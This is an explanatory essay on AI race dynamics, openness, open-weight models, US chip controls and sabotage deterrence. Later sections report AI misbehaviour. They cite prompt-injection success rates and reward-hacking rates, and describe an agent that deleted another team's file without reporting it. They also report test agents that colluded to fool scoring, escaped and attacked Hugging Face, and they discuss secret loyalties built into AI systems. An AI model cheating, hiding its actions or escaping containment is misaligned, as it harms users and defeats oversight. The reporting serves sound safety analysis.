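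Roussel and colleagues stress that racing is most tempting near parity. But their formulas also show that parity can help states agree to a pause, which needs the consent of both sides. If C is 2, equal states can sustain a pause. In the unequal case, the leader would pause, but the laggard would keep racing for a chance to overtake it. Parity can therefore intensify a race when states think a catastrophe would be fairly mild, but make a pause easier to agree on when they think it would be severe. However, the model covers a single decision, while real states would have to keep to the pause as their capabilities and fears changed.

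Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a race over time between two firms that can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. Let h be the danger of racing, expressed as an equivalent constant rate of disaster. The firms race if h is below (1 − g)(a − b). If h is above (1 − g)a, constant racing is not an equilibrium, but a careful alternative called "pacing" is. Between these values, either racing or pacing is possible. For example, if a is 2, b is 1 and g is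 one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

When the firms pace, a leader that has reached the limit of safe development slows down and lets the follower catch up. They then advance together, no faster than safety research. Safe development therefore ends in parity. The leader gives up its advantage because a disaster would hurt it more than an equal rival would. But if it starts too far ahead of safety research, it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

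Openness helps here because firms can respond to what they see. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival notices, and the more tempting it is to cheat. A long delay in detection can make pacing impossible between the two boundaries, although pacing can survive any delay above the higher one. The basic model leaves out this benefit of monitoring, which supports Bohr's argument for openness if rivals can use what they learn to enforce restraint.

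### Misuse and domination

The basic model and its extensions mostly leave out domination and misuse by the winner, which are the main reasons given for parity. Stafford and Trager allow for outsiders misusing a new technology, but none of the models described here includes deliberate harm by the winner as a separate kind of disaster. Enmity reflects how much competitors fear a rival's victory, and so affects how much they skimp on safety. But if the winner avoids an accident and then enslaves everyone else, the race is still a success in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

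A rough addition to their model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a lone developer would cause no accidents but would abuse its power with probability p, while two competitors would check each other so well that neither could abuse its power. If the competitors' capabilities are public and enmity is 1, they have a 42% chance of causing an accident, so two developers are safer than one only if p is above 42%. If enmity is 0.5, p only has to be above 23%. If neither competitor knows its own capability or its rival's, there is no accident risk, so two are safer whenever p is above zero.

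The assumption that the competitors would check each other is doubtful, because in the basic model the first team to finish takes the whole prize, even if it wins by a day. A second competitor therefore adds the risk of an accident without preventing domination. If p is 20%, the total risk at an enmity of 1 is about 54% with two competitors (42% plus 58% of p) and 20% with one. Parity during the race protects people only if the loser can still resist afterwards. That depends on how quickly the winner can turn a small lead into a decisive advantage, which was also the main uncertainty in the debate over nanotechnology.

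These models also leave out deterrence, separate defences and the chance that one group notices a flaw in a rival's work. They also omit some of the dangers of parity, such as false alarms and attacks meant to stop a challenger from catching up.

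## Open AI research and open-weight models

In 2015, the founders of OpenAI, now one of the leading AI developers, worried that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else. Their answer was to spread AI as widely as they safely could.

### OpenAI's founding argument

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, someone other than Google should get there first. In 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, then the most prominent laboratory trying to build general AI. In June 2015 Altman proposed creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and other messages from the founders.

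Greg Brockman, another founder, explained the reasoning in March 2016 in answers he drafted for the magazine *Wired*. He wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check", though he did not claim that OpenAI had all the answers. This argument extends the case for parity from a few rival groups to everyone. It works only if the others can stop a bad actor before the damage is done, which they could not do with Bostrom's "easy nukes" or a fast-spreading pathogen.

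OpenAI's plan to distribute general AI also required it to race, since it first had to build the technology, preferably before DeepMind did. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the terms of the race models, his enmity was high, and the founders responded to their fear of a monopoly by adding a competitor.

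OpenAI's founders had always put limits on openness. *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quotes OpenAI's website as saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The website's current version omits "safely". Altman had planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything would help with recruitment until then, and Musk answered "Yup".

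OpenAI then did roughly what Sutskever had described. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, for nine months. In 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, only through an online service. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but it kept its best models closed. By then OpenAI had become a business that needed billions of dollars for computing power. Such a company has reason to stop publishing even if nothing it makes is dangerous, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to safety.

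### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines how openness might affect a race to build AI at or far above human level. He uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as is practicable. He judges it by its effect on the control problem, which is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever holds such an AI uses it for the common good.

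If all developers have the same algorithms, they will differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. This partly helps with the political problem. Musk said that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have "AI superpower", and Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely.

The same closeness makes the control problem harder. If making an AI safe takes six months of extra work, which nobody can start until the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a year's lead can stop and do it, but one with only a month's lead would fall behind, perhaps to someone less careful. The difficulty is similar if safety reduces performance, for example because a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept the handicap for a while and use the time to improve its methods or reach a global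 agreement against unsafe versions.

A larger field is also more likely to include someone who will go ahead without safeguards, much as in the unilateralist's curse, and it would be harder for everyone in it to agree to hold back.

It is less clear who gains influence from openness. When algorithms are public, computing power matters more, which tends to favour existing governments and wealthy companies because they can afford more of it. But if computing power is already plentiful and only one last idea is missing, a small team could supply that idea by building on published work. Openness would then make it more likely that a small group gains control of the future. The enormous cost of training today's leading models suggests that computing power is the tighter limit for now.

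Brockman had hoped that many AIs of similar capability would restrain any that went wrong. Bostrom points out that competition among many humans did little to protect other hominid species. Openness also encourages copying, and AIs copied from one design might share the same flaw, which could leave no sound AI to contain a faulty one.

Openness helps with the control problem in one way, by letting in outside critics, who should improve safety work more than they improve performance. A developer soon finds out if its AI performs badly, but it gets much less feedback on whether the AI is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. For this reason Bostrom favours openness about safety methods, goals and plans, and is more wary of publishing code and science late in a race. He considers the policy Sutskever had described, of starting open and closing later. Its drawback is that openness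 a developer can withdraw does not commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, a commitment that might persuade rivals not to race.

The argument about lost time depends on the leader using its lead for safety. The leader could instead use that time to get further ahead or prepare to dominate everyone else. Someone who trusts no developer with that choice can accept all of Bostrom's analysis and still prefer a close race.

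### Disclosing the direction of research

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, proposes a more limited kind of openness as a way to stop a single AI system from dominating the world. Researchers whose work might lead to a decisive breakthrough would disclose its general direction, roughly what public knowledge it draws on, and some of its possible consequences, but keep the details to themselves. Other countries could then prepare to resist, while the researchers' own country would give up little.

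Wu argues that resisting domination usually takes less time than achieving it. Chemists discovered fission in 1938, but nobody exploded an atomic bomb until July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. In that time, competitors can make the same breakthrough or find something that counters it. Wu also expects people to be safer with several powerful AI systems than with one, because each system would have reason to stop another from growing too strong.

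The bomb is a less encouraging example than Wu suggests, because nobody found a defence against it and the Soviet Union responded by building its own. A statement of direction may also reveal more than it appears to. For both the bomb and the bird flu viruses, one of the most useful facts for an imitator was that it could be done. Finally, the leader has the least to gain from disclosure, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had disclosed everything important. The proposal would work better with inspectors or legal protection for employees who report omissions. Despite these weaknesses, it gives would-be attackers far less help than publishing a working system does.

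### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. Other critics argued that publication helps defenders more than attackers, an argument they took from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them.

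Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to test that claim in any field. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether attackers can use it. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same two questions about defenders, and also how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to implement. The table applies the test to some of their examples.

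| Published knowledge | Defence | Putting the defence into use | Publication mainly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | A patch, often within weeks | Easy, through automatic updates | Defenders |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replacing the whole system of locks | Slow and costly, building by building | Attackers |
| How to make a new virus | A vaccine, if one is possible | Depends on the disease | Attackers, if there is no vaccine |
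| How to enrich uranium | None that is adequate | Not applicable | Attackers |

Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI is often less like software than its researchers assume, because people can misuse it to exploit human habits that nobody can patch. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Automatic detection helps only up to a point. Grover is a model designed to write fake news so that others could study it. Its developers found that articles that got past their detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. A system for spotting fake voices might also have to monitor everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

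They reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible response to the unilateralist's curse, but it works only if the rest of the field follows, because a laboratory that alone withholds what everyone else publishes gives up the credit and protects almost nobody.

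The test covers only misuse. It leaves out the ordinary benefits of science and the risk of one group dominating, which was OpenAI's reason for openness. Its result also differs between parts of a publication. New ideas mostly help capable laboratories, and code helps less skilled people. Trained weights help anyone who could not afford to train a model themselves, which is nearly everyone, because a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

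### What releasing the weights changes

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in 2024 and about three months on average in October 2025. It used different measures for the two estimates, so the gap may have narrowed less than they imply. Some trailing developers keep up partly through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of better ones.

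A lag of a few months is close to parity in most technologies, but it may not be in AI if a small lead can quickly become a decisive advantage. Downloading a model also does not provide the computers to run it. If a company can run a million copies of a model and a university can run only ten, the company has far more power even though both have the same technology. Open weights do keep users from depending on one supplier, since no company or government can take away a model that people already have. They protect less well against a leader with better models and far more computing power, and they depend on developers who are behind continuing to release their models.

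Downloaded weights are permanent, which protects users but also prevents the developer from correcting a mistake. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban an account, add a filter or withdraw the model, but none of these measures affects copies that people have downloaded. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200. Releasing weights only to approved people is not much safer. Earlier that year Meta gave the first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and the weights were on the open internet about a week later.

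Even honest users of open-weight models face more risk. One danger is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which open-weight models did much worse than closed ones. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Google can also protect every user of its service at once by improving its defences, whereas everyone running a downloaded model has to install a new version.

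Supporters of open weights reply that a model's risk should be compared with what people can already do using search engines and existing models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that research had not yet shown how much risk open models add by this measure. The comparison is fair for a single release but can mislead over a series. If each of twenty releases makes an attack only 5% more likely than the one before, no single release looks important, but together they make an attack about 2.7 times as likely. A developer who is unsure about a model can release it later but cannot take a release back, which favours waiting when the possible harm is an epidemic and matters much less when it is more spam.

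### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Some writers expect dangerous capabilities to spread and want to prepare for it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in April 2025 that nonproliferation, the attempt to keep a capability in few hands, is the wrong approach to AI misuse. The first developer to reach a capability may need huge resources, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. If that cost fell by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.2 million in four years and $140,000 in six. Restrictions that at first covered a handful of companies would eventually have to cover small firms and hobbyists, which would require intrusive surveillance.

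Toner would instead have governments and companies prepare during the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". They can see from the leading models what is coming. This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, though here the time to prepare depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went further the same month in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile, because it concentrates power in a few companies and leaves many products dependent on the same few models and their flaws. They would put most defences close to where the harm occurs. Asking a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can still block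 messages that link to a fraudulent site.

This is convincing for fraud and for many attacks on software. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied a similar idea to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. It gave the model to selected companies and open-source projects, rather than releasing it generally, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had similar tools.

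Pathogens are harder to defend against. The first COVID-19 vaccines won approval almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. If open-weight models follow the leaders by a few months, defenders would have less time than that. Governments would have to prepare before any model had the dangerous capability, with measures that work against many diseases, such as DNA screening, better ventilation and stocks of masks. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, but a few attackers would not have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

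Resilience and restriction are less opposed than they sound in this debate, because each month that a developer delays releasing dangerous weights gives defenders another month to prepare. The delay achieves little if nobody uses it, as with the bird flu papers, but defenders working to a deadline have good reason to want more time.

### Several developers as a guard against coups

Resilience mainly addresses misuse by outsiders, but the people who control the most capable AI could misuse it too. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, described how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. People planning a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, the planners would no longer need that cooperation.

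Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. The head of a state or company could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then use widely. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Having several developers of similar capability directly addresses the problem of exclusive access, and it can help against secret loyalties. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of selling systems with a secret loyalty. A government that buys everything from one developer then has a 2% chance that all its systems are compromised. If it divides its purchases equally among three developers whose chances are independent, it has a 5.9% chance that at least one developer's systems are compromised, but only about a 0.12% chance that two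 or more developers' systems are. Splitting its purchases makes the government safer if plotters would need most of its systems, but less safe if a third would be enough. The chances are not independent if the developers all build on the same open-weight model.

Having more developers offers little protection against a national leader who can legally require every company in the country to supply obedient systems. That protection has to come from laws about whom military and police systems obey, and from training the systems to refuse illegal orders.

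This argument for parity also does not require open weights. A developer could give legislators, courts and independent auditors access to its best systems without publishing the weights. Publishing them would reach more potential defenders but would also help plotters in countries whose governments have no comparable systems.

The drawback is a closer race. In an earlier essay, Hadshar and Davidson leaned against merging Western countries' AI efforts into a single project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, and they were unsure how far a merger would ease the race with China. Their preference makes sense if a coup is a larger danger than an accident caused by haste, but nobody has good estimates of either risk.

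### Whether similar capability brings similar safety

Having several leading developers would be more reassuring if they were all equally careful. In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published results from a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. The table gives the average share of runs, across 25 scenarios, in which agents cheated.

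| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The first three come from the developers of the strongest public models, yet Gemini 4 Neon's cheating rate is ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's. Some of the difference may be due to chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the gap between Anthropic and Google is less certain than the one between OpenAI and Google. Rates also differ between models from the same developer, with Claude Opus 5 cheating in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

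The ranking of developers also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best on indirect prompt injection. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's in AISI's cybersecurity tests, though most of the models were older. AISI recorded attempts to cheat in 7.8% and 9.1% of runs for two Anthropic models, and in 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a reason for other groups to repeat the comparison.

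AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, not only on how capable they are. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) likewise finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, although they cheat in more sophisticated ways. A laggard that catches up in capability therefore does not automatically catch up in safety, although it does in some of the race models.

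A good score doesn't guarantee good behavior either. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the scoring system. Agents in the test escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Five months later, OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

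The chance that at least one model cheats depends heavily on which rivals are included, though cheating on an office task is far less serious than a catastrophe. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each attempted one typical task, the chance that at least one would cheat is about 5%, assuming they cheat independently. Adding Gemini 4 Neon raises it to 12%, and adding Grok 4.7 as well raises it to 57%.

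Kolter hopes that published scores will start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety as well as capability. That could well work for cheating, because a customer whose files disappear has a reason to switch to another model. It is less likely to work for dangers that mostly affect people who aren't customers, such as help with making a pathogen.

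## The United States and China, chip controls and threatened sabotage

The companies with the strongest AI models are American and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese, so the race between companies is also a race between two nuclear-armed states. The United States has mostly tried to keep China behind by restricting its access to the chips that train and run AI models. An alternative proposal accepts that each country could sabotage the other's AI projects, and relies on that threat to deter both from seeking a decisive advantage.

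### What the chip controls cover

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips. This makes chips much easier to restrict than ideas. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It normally refused to grant these licences.

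Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the limits. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version with slower connections. The Commerce Department extended the rule to cover that version in October 2023, and Nvidia produced a much weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, then allowed it again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue.

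The H200 was a larger concession because it is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the measure in the rules. In January 2026 Commerce stopped presuming it would refuse H200 licences and began judging each application separately, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

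By then the Chinese government was also holding the chips back. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

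In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, according to ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026), which cites Reuters. Later that month Nvidia announced, without explanation, that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October at $2.4 billion. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. If the Hong Kong figure is right, Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of the 600,000 as sales.

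The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets it out, the bureau being the part of Commerce that runs export controls. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to:

- China, Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes, more than twenty in all
- companies with headquarters in those places, wherever the chips will be
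- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, unless the buyer is an American company
- data centres anywhere in the world that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in the embargoed countries or Macau

The restriction on Chinese-owned companies abroad dates from November 2023. Exporters had become unsure whether it still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that it did. The restriction on renting is new. Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent the same chip over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia.

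Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for renting as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. At typical efficiency, they would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the largest training runs have already used more than that. A Chinese company could still rent just under the limit from each of twenty unconnected data centres, for a total of about 15,000 chips. It could hardly train one large model on unlinked chips, but it could run many copies of a model it already had.

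The new rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced. That rule would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Without it, American export law has detailed controls on AI chips but no controls specifically on AI models.

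### Smuggling and distillation

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) notes that he had never acknowledged this before. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senators asked him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly agreed to $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some of those chips may have gone to China.

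Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors have documented much smaller amounts. One network they exposed in December 2025 had exported or tried to export $160 million worth. A supply of 140,000 smuggled chips would be enough for several large training clusters, but Chinese companies would still pay more for chips they could not get repaired, and would get far fewer than they would buy in an open market.

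AI capabilities can also cross the border without hardware, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported testing two ways to improve the reasoning of a mid-sized open-weight model. The model scored 47% on a hard mathematics competition after training by trial and error, and 73% after training on answers from DeepSeek's own much larger model, R1.

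DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but American companies say Chinese rivals also distill American models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and its figures do not show how much the exchanges improved the rivals' models. Developers can close suspicious accounts and hide a model's reasoning, but as long as they sell its answers to the public, they cannot keep them from everyone who might train on them.

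Distillation narrows a gap more easily than it reverses one, because the copying company needs a better model to copy. It may also pass on ability without safeguards, since a model trained on correct chemistry answers has not necessarily learned which chemistry questions to refuse.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI found early in 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (the range was four to fourteen). The gap in computing power is wider. In a May 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers, Epoch found about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China, although the survey covered only a small part of the world's total. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, while Huawei, China's main designer of them, could make at most 200,000 in 2025, according to a June 2025 estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, the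 US official in charge of export controls.

The computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- or fivefold a year, so a country with a fifth as much computing power would trail by about a year if nothing else differed. Chinese models have trailed by somewhat less than that, probably because distillation, published research and efficient engineering make up part of the shortfall. National totals of computing power are an imperfect guide, however, because a country can concentrate its chips on a few projects.

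The controls seem to have hindered Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. With fewer chips, developers can also run fewer copies of each model, which may matter more than being a few months behind on a benchmark.

### The case for a lead and the danger of provocation

Supporters of an American lead fear what an authoritarian state would do with a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would let whoever had it dominate everyone else. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote the same year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote and respond to both men in *The Manhattan Trap*.

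Aschenbrenner also thought, as Drexler did about nanotechnology, that a healthy lead would leave time for safety. A seven-month lead would allow some caution, though people disagree about how much of it the United States could safely give up. A more modest case for controls does not depend on superintelligence. The Commerce Department justifies its rule on the grounds that advanced AI could help with weapons design and cyberattacks, which would be reason enough to deny chips to a military rival.

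Critics reply that controls provoke the competition they are meant to win, because they give China a strong reason to make its own chips. James reports that Chinese chips were already taking over the home market when the first H200s arrived. Huang has long argued that giving up that market harms the United States. He has an obvious interest in selling there, but Beijing's conduct supports part of his argument. Its decision to keep out the 600,000 chips makes sense if it values independence from American suppliers more than the fastest possible AI progress.

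In 2017, five years before the controls began, the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the controls did not create China's ambition. They may have given the United States a lead now in exchange for less influence later, since it can no longer withhold chips from a country that makes its own. That trade is good for someone who expects AI to become decisive within two or three years, but poor for someone who expects it to take fifteen.

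Controls may also make each side more afraid of the other's victory. In the basic race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. If controls doubled both the American lead and enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before. Historians of power transition would add that a state that sees itself falling permanently behind has a reason to act early, as Japan did in 1941. The most dangerous early action by China would be an attack on Taiwan, where the chips come from.

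### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different policy in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, considers a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. That state can dominate its rivals if it succeeds and keeps control of the system, but everyone may die if it loses control. They argue that because both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, the rivals will disable the project before it finishes, and that no state will make the attempt because every state can foresee this.

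They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes the position of the United States and China, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. It requires only that both governments recognise their situation, not that they sign a treaty.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of development would take a year. They think a state that ran such a recursion at full speed would probably lose control, but that a state afraid of losing a race might accept a risk of 10% or more.

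Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other policies. They argue that leaving AI unrestricted would arm terrorists. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. An American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission recommended in 2024, would be visible from space and would invite attack.

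*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes parity among a few states and restriction for everyone else. It argues that deterrence works on governments, which have something to lose, but not on terrorists, so states should keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. States would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each shipment, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the records placed them. Chips could also be built to report their location and to stop working if someone moved them to a forbidden country. Governments would agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

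The division is clearest in their advice on computer security, which is that AI companies should protect their models well enough to keep out terrorists and disloyal employees, but should not try to keep out the best foreign intelligence services. Keeping those services out would take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers who work at American companies. It would also make rivals more nervous, since a project that nobody can see into looks like a secret bid for dominance. Espionage thus gives rivals some of the reassurance that Bohr hoped openness would provide.

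This fits awkwardly with the current chip controls, which mainly target China rather than terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues support strict export controls, and one of their examples of a violation is a company in Singapore sending chips on to China. Yet they expect that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If they are right, controls that left China far behind would provoke the sabotage they hope to avoid. They suggest that China might come to guard its own chips out of self-interest, as Russia accepted American help in securing nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. That seems more likely if China does not see the system as a way of holding it back.

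### Whether threatened sabotage would deter

MAIM depends on rivals being able to detect a dangerous project in time. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, and companies with thousands of employees leak information. But a data centre looks much the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to build a superintelligence. In August 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that watching data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods that needs less computing power, and that it would be dangerous either to miss a real threat or to see one that isn't there.

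Even accurate intelligence services could cause many harmless projects to be sabotaged if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose that one large project in twenty is such a bid, and that intelligence services recognise 90% of these bids but also mistake 5% of harmless projects for one. Out of a hundred projects, they would correctly identify four or five and wrongly accuse about five more, so about half of the sabotage would hit harmless projects. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce such errors through inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules. Nobody has yet built an inspector like this that both governments would trust.

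The threat must also be strong enough. Let d be the chance that rivals disable the project, G what a state gains if it succeeds, and L what it loses if they disable it. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − d)G is greater than dL, which means that

d < G/(G + L).

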